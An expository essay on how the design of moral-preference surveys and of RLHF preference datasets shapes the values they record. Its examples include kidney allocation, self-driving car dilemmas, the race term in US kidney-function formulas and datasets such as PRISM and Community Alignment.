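Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a name to the condition that fails in this example. Two versions of a scenario are *information equivalent* if switching between them does not change what respondents believe about the background facts. Let Z be the version a respondent reads (1 if the patient is younger, 0 if older) and let Bᵢ be respondent i's belief about a background fact, such as whether the patient has children. The condition is:

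Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every respondent i

In the worked example, the belief is 0.6 for the younger patient and 0.1 for the older. Randomly assigning the versions does not fix this, because respondents draw the inference after reading their version.

Dafoe and colleagues tested how common such inferences are by asking 3,080 Americans whether they would support using force against a country that was building a nuclear weapon. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers also asked about facts the scenario left out, such as the country's religion, wealth, oil reserves and past trade with the United States. The two groups gave different answers, on average, about all ten background facts measured. People who read "democracy" were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian ally.

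The team tried three remedies. Telling respondents that the situation was general, and not about a particular country, had almost no effect. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those facts and closely related ones, but not on religion, race or oil. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether a country stayed democratic. An assassin shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survived and so did democracy, and in the other he died and the army took over. Respondents then had little reason to think that the democracy differed from the dictatorship in other ways.

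That last remedy is hard to use in moral surveys, because a scenario can't plausibly say that someone's age was assigned at random. Designers mostly have to state the background facts instead, and each statement settles only the facts it covers and closely related ones. The inferences don't always overturn a conclusion, however. In every version of the nuclear experiment's scenario, people were less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy.

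The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed made similar inferences about kidney patients. Eight of the twenty interviewees used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. Another, comparing a patient with one dependent to a patient with none, pictured a child who would be nearly grown up after ten more years with the parent. The profile did not say whether the dependent was a child. Keswani and colleagues warn that people may fill such gaps differently at different times. An omitted feature can therefore bias answers and also make them less consistent.

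Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?*, came close to directly comparing what happens when a fact is left out with what happens when it is stated to be equal. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 29 pairs of kidney patients. One group saw whether each patient had once donated a kidney, how long they had waited and how severe their disease was. The other group also saw each patient's predicted chance of being alive five years after the transplant. Even when this prediction was the same for both patients, it changed how much weight people gave to the other facts, though the researchers had expected it to make no difference. One plausible reason is that people without a prediction use disease severity and waiting time to guess at survival, and stop once they have a number.

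In a second experiment, the researchers varied whether the prediction came from a doctor or an AI system. Respondents relied more on the AI's prediction than on the doctor's, and gave less weight to the other facts when they saw it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the AI's figure as a summary of everything else on the screen. The experiments show that a designer can change the weights by adding one line, but they don't settle which set of weights more accurately describes what people value.

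The right weight depends on how the hospital will use it. If the hospital will know only a patient's age, 1.0 correctly predicts whom the public would choose with the same information. If its records also show whether patients have children, 1.0 is wrong. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose separating a feature's direct effect from the effect of what people infer from it by telling only some respondents the background fact. In the invented example, the weight is 0.5 among respondents who know that neither patient has children and 1.0 among the others, so half of the apparent preference for youth comes from assumptions about children.

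### Why an average effect depends on the other features

Even when respondents infer nothing, an average marginal component effect depends on the mix of scenarios, as with the doctors and janitors in the immigration experiment. In an invented self-driving car survey, the chance of sparing a young pedestrian exceeds the chance of sparing an old one by 0.6 when pedestrians cross lawfully and by 0.2 when they cross unlawfully. The average difference is 0.40 if half of the scenarios involve lawful crossing and 0.56 if 90% do.

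The two averages differ by (0.6 − 0.2) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, shows for the general case that such averages differ only if the effect of one feature depends on another feature and the mix of scenarios also differs.

A designer can't avoid this by leaving the legality of the crossing off the feature list. The effect is 0.6 if the designer tells respondents that everyone crosses lawfully. If the designer doesn't mention legality, the result is an average of the effects for lawful and unlawful crossing, weighted by the share of pedestrians respondents imagine to be crossing lawfully, which the designer doesn't know.

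Most researchers pay little attention to how often each feature value appears in their profiles. Among the conjoint studies in political science journals that de la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed, 88% made every value of every feature equally likely, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text. De la Cuesta and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 Americans chose between imaginary politicians. The original analysis found that being a woman made almost no difference to candidates for Congress. But two-thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral on abortion or pro-choice, compared with three of 296 actual Republican legislators. When the profiles were weighted to resemble the real Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

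They also reanalysed an experiment by Peterson, who always showed a candidate's party but varied how many of nine other facts respondents saw. Respondents favoured their own party less when they saw more facts, and the candidate's positions on abortion and government spending accounted for most of the change. So part of what looks like party loyalty in a short survey is a guess about policy, just as part of the preference for youth in the worked example is a guess about children.

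De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a target population, real or hypothetical, and match it instead of defaulting to equal weights. This is better for a survey that will guide real decisions. For kidney allocation, though, the obvious target is the list of patients now waiting, and that list depends on earlier decisions about who could join it and when.

### Race in the US kidney-function formula

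Doctors estimate kidney function from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The usual US formulas also had a term for race, which gave Black patients a higher estimate, meaning healthier kidneys, than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). The difference was about 16% to 18%, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*.

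The developers included the race term because, in their data, Black participants had better measured kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. Race was a proxy, an included feature that carries information about an omitted one. It stood for whatever else was raising creatinine, which the formula left out.

The proxy affected access to transplants, because a low enough estimate is one way a patient can start to accumulate waiting time. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant policy, warned that the race term could make estimates too high and so delay treatment. A Black patient could start accumulating waiting time later than a white patient with the same blood test result.

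In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the race term. It weighed six things, including agreement with measured kidney function, the consequences for patients' care and whether the approach was centred on patients, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. In September 2021 it recommended a new formula without race, as the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021) announced. From July 2022, OPTN banned formulas with a race term.

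There were two ways to take race out of the formula, and they match two of the ways to leave a feature out of a survey model. One is to keep the old formula and delete the race term, which is like fitting a weight and then not using it. Everyone then gets the estimate that the old formula gave to people who were not Black. The other is to drop race and fit the formula again, which moves the remaining terms toward the average of the whole sample. The task force chose to refit. Deletion can produce large errors. In *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, which pools earlier comparisons with measured kidney function, the formula with the largest underestimate for Black patients was one with its race term deleted. Its estimates were too low by 12.3 units on average, on a scale where healthy kidneys usually score 90 or more.

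The evidence on accuracy did not settle whether race belonged in the formula. The same analysis found that formulas with a race term tended to overestimate Black patients' kidney function. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* found that removing the race term improved accuracy in most studies, but it covered studies from around the world and did not include the new US formula.

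Taking race out of the estimate also had drawbacks. Doctors use it to set chemotherapy doses, and an estimate that is too low can lead them to give too little of the drug. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients from early-stage cancer trials. Without the race term, the number who would be ineligible for a drug or need a dose adjustment because of their estimated kidney function rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug.

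A lower estimate therefore helps a patient who needs a transplant and may harm one who needs chemotherapy. Including the race term meant accepting later listing for some Black patients in return for a closer statistical fit in the developers' data, while excluding it meant accepting different errors. The American Society of Transplantation's *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* supported exclusion on the grounds that race is a social and not a biological construct, and that using it in clinical formulas contributes to health disparities. This argument combines a claim about what race is with a judgment about which errors a health system should tolerate. Either choice required a value judgment that the task force could not have settled by testing accuracy.

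The task force also recommended wider use of cystatin C, a second marker in the blood, to confirm the estimate. If there is money for it, measuring more of what matters directly is usually better than arguing over the proxy.

The old formula also affected waiting time, a seemingly race-neutral feature that kidney surveys often use. Its race term had shortened the recorded waiting time of many Black patients, and from January 2023 OPTN required transplant programmes to restore the lost time. *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (epocrates, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 candidates had received extra time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years, and that the policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. A rule that rewarded years on the list would have carried the effect of the old race term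 into its decisions, even if no respondent had seen a patient's race.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, expect problems of this kind. They want to hide race from respondents but note that postal codes and other facts can still indicate it. They propose comparing how often otherwise similar Black and white patients get the kidney, then correcting the system for any difference. This requires recording each patient's race, so a designer who wants race to have no influence on the results may have to collect it. The comparison would also miss the effect of the old formula, because it would treat a shortened waiting time as a genuine difference between patients.

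### The case for showing fewer facts

Designers can reasonably reply that longer descriptions tire people and make their answers noisier. Chan and colleagues say they simplified their scenarios to learn people's preferences efficiently. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that too many complex features may confuse respondents. Extra facts can also make a scenario hard to believe, as in Dafoe and colleagues' example of a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law.

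Showing people a fact also doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Keswani and colleagues described each patient with six features, and at least seven of the twenty interviewees ignored small differences on features they considered relevant. In difficult comparisons, eight based their decision on a single feature. Some of this was considered judgment, as when one interviewee thought that two more years of waiting mattered less than five more years of life, but some was probably just a way to make a hard choice easier.

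But noise and omission affect the learned rule differently. Suppose the longer description tires the invented respondents so much that they answer a fifth of the questions at random. Estimated from pairs that differ in only one fact, the weight for being younger falls from 0.5 to about 0.40, and the weight for children from 1.0 to about 0.78. Both are too small, but the rule still ranks an older parent above a younger patient without children, as the respondents would. More respondents would reduce the uncertainty from the random answers, but if the survey doesn't mention children, they would only make the researcher more certain of an incorrect age weight of 1.0.

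The designer's reply is stronger if tired people stop reading partway, as Hainmueller and colleagues warned, instead of answering at random. Facts near the bottom are then in effect omitted, but the researcher believes the respondents saw them. If each respondent gets the facts in a different order, different facts go unread, but some still do. How quickly fatigue sets in is also disputed. Research by Bansak, Hainmueller and others suggests that the burden grows only slowly as a conjoint survey adds features.

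A designer with room for only one more feature can use the bias formula to choose it. An omitted feature distorts the other weights when people care about it and also associate it with something on the list. Dependent children meet both conditions in a survey about age. Past kidney donation might matter a lot to respondents, but if they don't connect it with age, omitting it has little effect on the age weight, and the rule lacks only a weight for donation. If the survey can't vary another feature, it can state that neither patient has children. This adds no new comparisons and keeps respondents' guesses about children out of the age weight, but it gives the hospital no guidance on what to do about parents.

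## Writing the scenarios, the answer options and the question

A survey can include every fact respondents care about and still give them no way to express their view. Someone who thinks a self-driving car should ignore whether a pedestrian is a man or a woman can't say so if the only answers are to save the man or to save the woman.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray tested how much this matters for the Moral Machine's features. They put eight questions, one per feature, to 2,352 people in roughly representative samples from the United States and Britain. A randomly selected 1,129 of them had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally.

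People who had to choose whom to save gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's visitors, and 87.7% of them saved women over men. In the group that could choose equal treatment, 97.9% chose it for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The two results for sex are compatible. If nearly everyone thinks sex should not count, a forced choice makes them break a tie, and a slight preference shared by most people is enough to produce 87.7%. The Bradley–Terry model would turn that percentage into a score difference of ln(0.877/0.123), or about 2.0. A rule with that weight would strongly favour women, although almost nobody in the other group wanted sex to count.

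Bigman and Gray then asked 993 Americans which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One car would decide using only features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, while the other would also use people's age, sex and status. The car that ignored personal features received 89.9% of the votes.

Bigman and Gray illustrate their argument with race. If the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the pooled answers might have revealed a racial bias, but they would not have shown that people want cars to discriminate by race. Bigman and Gray think the same is true of sex, age and status. If they are right, adding a sensitive feature to a forced-choice survey can make the resulting rule worse, because the rule then gives weight to a feature that respondents would have excluded.

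They accept that people who discriminate in practice often endorse equality when asked. This is a serious problem for a study of behaviour, but less so for a study meant to set a rule.

Awad and colleagues objected to the wording in a reply in the same journal. The other two answers said the car would kill someone, but the equal-treatment answer did not contain the word "kill". It could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive.

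Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a further study of 843 Americans, they reworded the equal-treatment answer to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues compared the two sets of results and found that, on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with the new wording. Some of that drop may be due to the different sample, since the respondents in the further study came from Mechanical Turk.

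Awad and colleagues concede that Moral Machine visitors could not state a preference for equality directly, but they also argue that visitors could have expressed one by ignoring age and deciding on something else. If millions had done so, age would have come last among the nine features. But in the scenarios that tested age, the software matched the characters in every other respect, so visitors could only have based their choice on the situation, such as whether the car swerved.

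The sliders that visitors could use after their scenarios are a useful third measure, because they had a midpoint for equal treatment but did not describe it in words. The most common position was equal treatment for sex, fitness and status, as Bigman and Gray would expect, but for age the most common position favoured the young. However, the software started each slider at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, which may have influenced the answers. For each slider, the pattern was similar among people who had moved it, but they too had just made 13 forced choices. The preference for ignoring sex, fitness and status therefore appears with both methods, while the preference about age depends on how researchers ask.

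### What a coin flip may mean

People who can't decide, or don't want to, also have no suitable answer in a forced choice. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups of about 60 people. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group had to pick a patient, and the other could also choose to flip a coin.

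The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers (30%). For one pair of patients, 54 of the 60 people who had to pick a patient picked the same one, which looks like a near-consensus. When the coin was available, 35 of 62 people chose it and only 22 picked that patient.

Researchers often either discard undecided answers or count each one as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduced the result from people who had to choose, who gave the more popular patient in each pair 83% of their votes. In the group that could flip a coin instead, that figure was 89% after discarding the flips and 77% after splitting them. If the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped the coin picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose, so they leaned the same way as everyone else but less strongly.

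The same patient won all 15 pairs in both groups, so the coin would not have changed any majority decision here, but it could change a closer one. In an invented example from McElfresh and colleagues, X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when all sixteen voters have to choose. When voters can say they are undecided, seven do, and Y leads by 5 to 4.

A coin-flip option can also show that people think a difference is too small to matter. McElfresh and colleagues report that, when forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to a patient who had three drinks a week over an otherwise identical patient who had four. Most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A researcher who saw only the forced choices would conclude that people think one drink a week should decide who gets the kidney.

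People have other reasons to flip a coin. They may think both patients have very strong claims, or that neither has a strong one. They may be unable to weigh one patient against the other when each is better in some respect. Some don't want to be responsible for the choice, and some think an equal chance is the fairest way to allocate a kidney.

These reasons produce different patterns of answers. McElfresh and colleagues gave each possible answer a score and assumed that people are more likely to give answers with higher scores. For someone who flips when the patients seem too similar, picking A scores u(A) − u(B), picking B scores u(B) − u(A), and flipping has a fixed score λ:

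P(flip) = exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + exp(u(A) − u(B)) + exp(u(B) − u(A)))

If λ is 1, this person flips 55% of the time when the patients' scores differ by 0.5, and 27% of the time when they differ by 2. Someone who flips because both patients have strong claims will flip more often when both scores are high, even if the gap stays the same.

In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues fitted these models to 106 people who had used the coin at least once in 40 comparisons. The "too similar" model predicted best for 27% of them and the "both have strong claims" model for 21%. For another 28%, the best predictor was a neural network, which doesn't explain the flips. With only 20 answers to fit each person's models and 20 to test them, the results can't reliably show why any one person flipped, but they are good evidence against treating every flip as a tie.

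If people think an equal chance is fair, the hospital should hold a lottery, but if they can't weigh the patients' claims, they might prefer to leave the decision to a doctor. A survey should therefore offer "give them an equal chance" and "I can't decide" as separate answers.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, looked for indecision in the transcripts of the twenty kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues. Each interviewee had talked through three pairs of patients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so on two or more pairs.

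Flanigan and Si tested how forcing an answer affects the learned weights by simulating respondents who were sometimes undecided. When undecided respondents had to choose, they picked at random, went by their most important feature or chose the patient most like themselves. The errors in the learned weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions were nearly as good on average, but in the worst cases they lost 17% to 39% of the value at stake.

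Letting the simulated respondents report indecision also made learning faster. In one typical setting, about 25 questions with that option gave more accurate weights than 100 forced choices, because an undecided answer shows that two patients' claims are closely balanced or that little is at stake. Real respondents' answers may be less informative because, as Flanigan and Si point out, some people might say they are undecided just to avoid the effort of choosing.

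### Adding a compromise

Sometimes people reject both options because they can think of a better one. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared offering two options with offering four in 307 dilemmas. About half of the dilemmas came from film plots, and the rest involved AI systems in risky situations. The two extra options were a compromise that kept something from both sides and a "reframed" option that changed the problem, for example by considering someone the original options had ignored.

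Five people judged each four-option dilemma, and Choi and colleagues took the majority answer. That answer was one of the two added options in about 61% of the dilemmas, only modestly above the 50% that random picking would give. The compromise won about 36%, clearly more than the 25% expected by chance, but the reframed option won 25%, no better than chance.

The 307 dilemmas produced 1,535 answers, enough to show that these participants liked compromises across a wide range of subjects. But five answers are too few to show how the public would divide over a single dilemma, because one or two different judges could have changed the majority. Choi and colleagues also cite a much larger experiment on war dilemmas, in which 71% of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option at least once.

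The added options also changed which values people appeared to hold. Choi and colleagues used an AI model to label the value behind each chosen option. In the film-based dilemmas, the share of choices labelled as justice fell by 3.7 percentage points when people had four options, while the share labelled as wisdom rose by 5.8 points. These shifts are small and depend on the model's labels, but a researcher using the two-option version would have described the group's values differently.

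A designer who adds a compromise also has to decide who writes it. People in the study chose the added options about equally often whether a person or OpenAI's GPT-5 had written them. The 15 language models in the study chose the human-written options 41% of the time and the GPT-5-written options 82% of the time. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a reason not to use language models to test whether answer options are fair.

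### Views about the whole rule

A compromise isn't always possible in a single case, because one kidney can't go to two people. But a rule applied across many cases can divide kidneys between groups, and some people have moral views about that division.

Flanigan and Si use *priority* for a standard by which someone judges a whole decision rule. Some priorities can be applied one case at a time. For example, a person who wants to save as many years of life as possible can choose between any two patients without knowing what happens to anyone else. Proportionality, the view that each group should get its fair share of benefits or harms, can't be applied this way, because the right choice in one case depends on what the rule does in the others.

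Suppose a hospital has two kidneys to allocate. Each time, it must choose between an urban patient and a rural patient who are otherwise alike, and the patient who goes without dies. Here are two possible rules:

| Rule | First kidney | Second kidney | Urban deaths | Rural deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always urban | urban patient | urban patient | 0 | 2 |
| One each | urban patient | rural patient | 1 | 1 |

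Someone who cares only about equal harm to the two groups strongly prefers "one each". A question about the first kidney can't reveal this preference, because both rules give that kidney to the urban patient. A question about the second kidney can't reveal it either, even though the rules differ there. The same person would be equally happy if the first kidney went to the rural patient and the second to the urban one, so they have no reason to choose either patient for the second.

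The same point can be put in numbers. Score each rule by taking the gap between each group's share of the kidneys and its target of one half, squaring the gaps and adding a minus sign:

- Always urban: −(0.5² + 0.5²) = −0.5
- One each: −(0² + 0²) = 0

Suppose the question is who should get the first kidney. Choosing the urban patient raises the rule's score by 0.5 if the second kidney will go to a rural patient, and choosing the rural patient raises it by the same amount if the second will go to an urban patient. The question leaves out what will happen to the second kidney, so these two reasons cancel out.

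Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable if its reasons cancel exactly in this way in every comparison. They prove that, in their model, someone with such a priority gives the same pattern of answers as someone without it. The proof assumes that people give no special weight to any particular guess about the other cases. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help detect the priority, because its reasons cancel in each one.

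This can lead to a rule that the respondent would hate. Suppose we rescale the equality score so that "one each" gets 1 and "always urban" gets 0. A person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and, because their family lives in a city, gives helping urban patients a weight of 0.1. "One each" then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and "always urban" scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. In the survey, however, equality cancels out and only the slight preference for urban patients affects the answers, so the learned rule is "always urban".

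Exact cancellation is a special case, and the reasons would no longer balance if this person thought that urban patients should get 55% of the kidneys. Giving the first kidney to the urban patient would raise the score by 0.60 if the second went to a rural patient, while giving it to the rural patient would raise the score by only 0.40 if the second went to an urban one. Someone who considered both possibilities equally likely would lean towards the urban patient in both questions. A standard model would again learn "always urban", which gives 100% of the kidneys to a group that should get 55% in this person's view. Here the answers contain some information about the priority, but treating each case separately leads the model to the wrong rule.

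Real respondents might treat the survey as a series of allocations and alternate their answers to keep things fair. The alternation would be a clue that the proof doesn't allow for, but a Bradley–Terry model would count it as noise. Flanigan and Si's result is also mathematical, and they did not measure how many people hold such priorities about kidneys or cars.

They propose asking people directly what they want from the rule as a whole, then using those priorities to interpret the comparisons. A designer could begin by showing respondents the total results of several rules, as in the table above. Freedman and colleagues' simulation produced figures like these, but their respondents judged only pairs of patients.

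### Changed minds and noise

Most moral surveys ask each question once, so they don't show how firmly people hold their views. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge pairs of kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session. To make the repeated pairs harder to recognise, the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the facts. They ran the study twice and analysed only the people who had given at least half of the requested answers, 19 in the first run and 52 in the second.

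Boerstler and colleagues counted an answer as changed if it differed from that person's more frequent answer to the same pair. On pairs where almost everyone agreed, people changed at most about 1% of their answers. On controversial pairs, the abstract gives an average of around 10–18%, and the averages for individual pairs range from 10% to 14%. This measure can't go above 50%. In the larger study, where each repeated pair appeared twice per session, someone who answered at random would score about 41%.

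Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of this instability. On the controversial pairs in the larger study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 for their usual one. They also changed their answers more often when their fitted scores for the two patients were close. People who would rather flip a coin might behave this way when a survey has no option for it, so some of the instability may come from the forced choice.

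Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. But models of a simulated respondent who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89%, so more than half of people's apparent inconsistency could come from fitting models to so few answers.

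A count of changed answers can't distinguish a change of mind from noise. Someone who chooses patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five gets the same score as someone who alternates. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues looked for such differences among 404 participants by checking whether both their answers to repeated pairs and the models fitted to each session were stable.

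They found several patterns:

- 147 people had stable answers and stable models, and relied on fewer features as the sessions went on.
- 49 people had stable answers but less stable models, and also came to rely on fewer features.
- 55 people had unstable answers but stable models, which looks like noise around a settled view.
- 153 people had unstable answers and unstable models, and the importance they gave to different features shifted a lot between sessions.

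Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on both measures, so these numbers don't show how common each pattern is among the public.

The patterns don't show their causes either. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a rule should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show which explanation is right for an individual, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. A simple way is to show respondents two of their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by and why.

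Models trained on one person's answers made wrong predictions about 16 percentage points more often when the person's answers and model were both unstable than when both were stable. A system that learns from everyone's choices in the same way will therefore represent some people much less accurately than others.

### Checking the wording

Designers can test many of these effects by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a survey. The order of the facts is the easiest to vary, and Boerstler and colleagues shuffled it for every pair.

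Wording can also hide the difference between killing someone and letting them die. In the classic trolley problem, people choose between sacrificing someone and doing nothing. In kidney surveys, people choose which patient should get the kidney, so both answers are actions. Boerstler and colleagues warn that findings about one kind of question may not apply to the other. In Bigman and Gray's question about age, both answers that treated the groups unequally had the car kill one group to save the other. Someone who thought the car should stay on course could not say so there, although a separate question covered action and inaction.

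Designers also often make outcomes nearly certain. Like Chan and colleagues, McElfresh and colleagues told respondents that the transplant was very likely to succeed, so people who would decide by the chance of success could hardly do so.

| Design choice | View it favours | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The only answers are patient A and patient B | Even a small difference between patients is a reason to choose one | Give a random half of respondents separate answers for "equal chance" and "can't decide" |
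| The same fact always comes first | The first fact matters most | Shuffle the facts and compare each one's weight by position |
| Both answers are actions | Letting someone die is as bad as killing them | Tell a random half which outcome will happen if nobody acts |
| Outcomes are certain or nearly certain | Who the patients are matters more than their chance of benefiting | Vary the chance of success and see whether the other weights change |

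## Choices hidden in the datasets that train and test language models

A typical record in a preference dataset for a language model holds a prompt, two to four candidate answers and one person's choice among them, but the dataset has no obvious list of features. Developers use such records in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model, which predicts how people would score an answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. The reward model usually has the same Bradley–Terry form that researchers fit to choices between kidney patients, with facts about the answers in place of facts about the patients.

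Designers still decide what people can express. They pick the prompts, and annotators, who rate the answers, can't say how a model should respond to someone who is suicidal if they see only questions about recipes and spreadsheets. Designers also pick the candidate answers, and annotators can choose only among those. The instructions and rating scale, which designers also set, determine how much of an annotator's judgment is recorded. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) give the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI told annotators to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, then collapsed their feedback into a single reward. Designers also discard some of the ratings they collect.

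### When every answer shares a value

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows how a dataset can miss a preference, using the example of someone who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, annotators can pick the kindest or the clearest, but their choices can't show whether they wanted a religious one.

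Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that when a Bradley–Terry model scores each answer as a weighted sum of its features, a comparison depends only on how the two answers' features differ. A feature that both answers share therefore cancels out.

In an invented example, a person chooses between two answers based on two features, religious content and warmth, and the person's weight for warmth is 2. Both answers are secular, so each has a value of 0 for religious content, and their values for warmth are 0.8 and 0.3. Their scores differ by 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the person picks the warmer answer 73% of the time. This percentage is the same whether the person's weight for religious content is −3, 0 or 3, so no number of comparisons like this one can be used to work out that weight.

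Zhang and colleagues had the polling firm YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how far models' usual answers fall short of what people want. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers for each. The researchers prepared three of the answers, one at each end of a value dimension and one in between. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Most prompts tested one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

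People in every country were spread widely across both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell at the secular and self-expression ends. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. This method favors the models because it counts people as matched even if they are far more secular than any model. But the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the Llama answer, which may make people look more different from the models than they are.

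Annotators usually see at most four answers to a prompt. When models wrote four answers independently, as is usual, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a survival answer 30% of the time. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

More diverse annotators would not have solved the problem either. Zhang and colleagues showed this with PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey and then talked with 21 language models. They kept the prompts and answers but replaced the human choices with those of an AI judge that always favored one value, for example by picking the more traditional answer. Even then, models trained on the data beat their original versions at expressing that value only about half the time, no better than chance. The team then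 had one model write all four answers to each prompt together and told it to represent diverse values. Training on those answers raised the win rate to around 70–90%.

Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, with one annotator per prompt.

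This is a clear improvement, but what counts as a diverse set of values now depends partly on a language model instead of the designer. Annotators still can't choose a view that the model doesn't generate. Even with the new instruction, 40% of the sets in the researchers' test had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer. The test also covers only two dimensions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people's values vary in other ways.

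### Different questions bring up different values

People who compare two answers tend to comment on how the answers differ. People who describe an ideal AI system can mention anything. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, compared the two kinds of comment. The first came from HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators explained why they preferred one answer to another. The second came from the PRISM survey, in which people wrote down the principles an AI system should always follow before they talked to any model. Bell and colleagues counted how often keywords for six themes appeared:

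| Theme | Reasons for a choice (HelpSteer2) | General principles (PRISM) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

The HelpSteer2 comments rarely mention fairness. Bell and colleagues suggest that this is because annotators seldom mention a value that the model already satisfies, which is a better explanation than the idea that hardly anyone cares about fairness. One PRISM participant asked for an AI that never gives "vile or unethical responses", but developers have already trained most chatbots to avoid those, so an annotator rarely sees one to object to. Users' comparisons therefore give less evidence that they care about a value when the model already satisfies it well.

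The PRISM question also affected the answers, because asking people to describe the "characteristics, personality traits or features" they wanted practically invites comments about tone. The two groups differed as well, and keyword counts are crude. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read the same PRISM answers and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, compared with the 33.1% that Bell and colleagues counted for factual accuracy. The table is good evidence that the source of the comments matters, but it is a poor measure of how many people hold each value.

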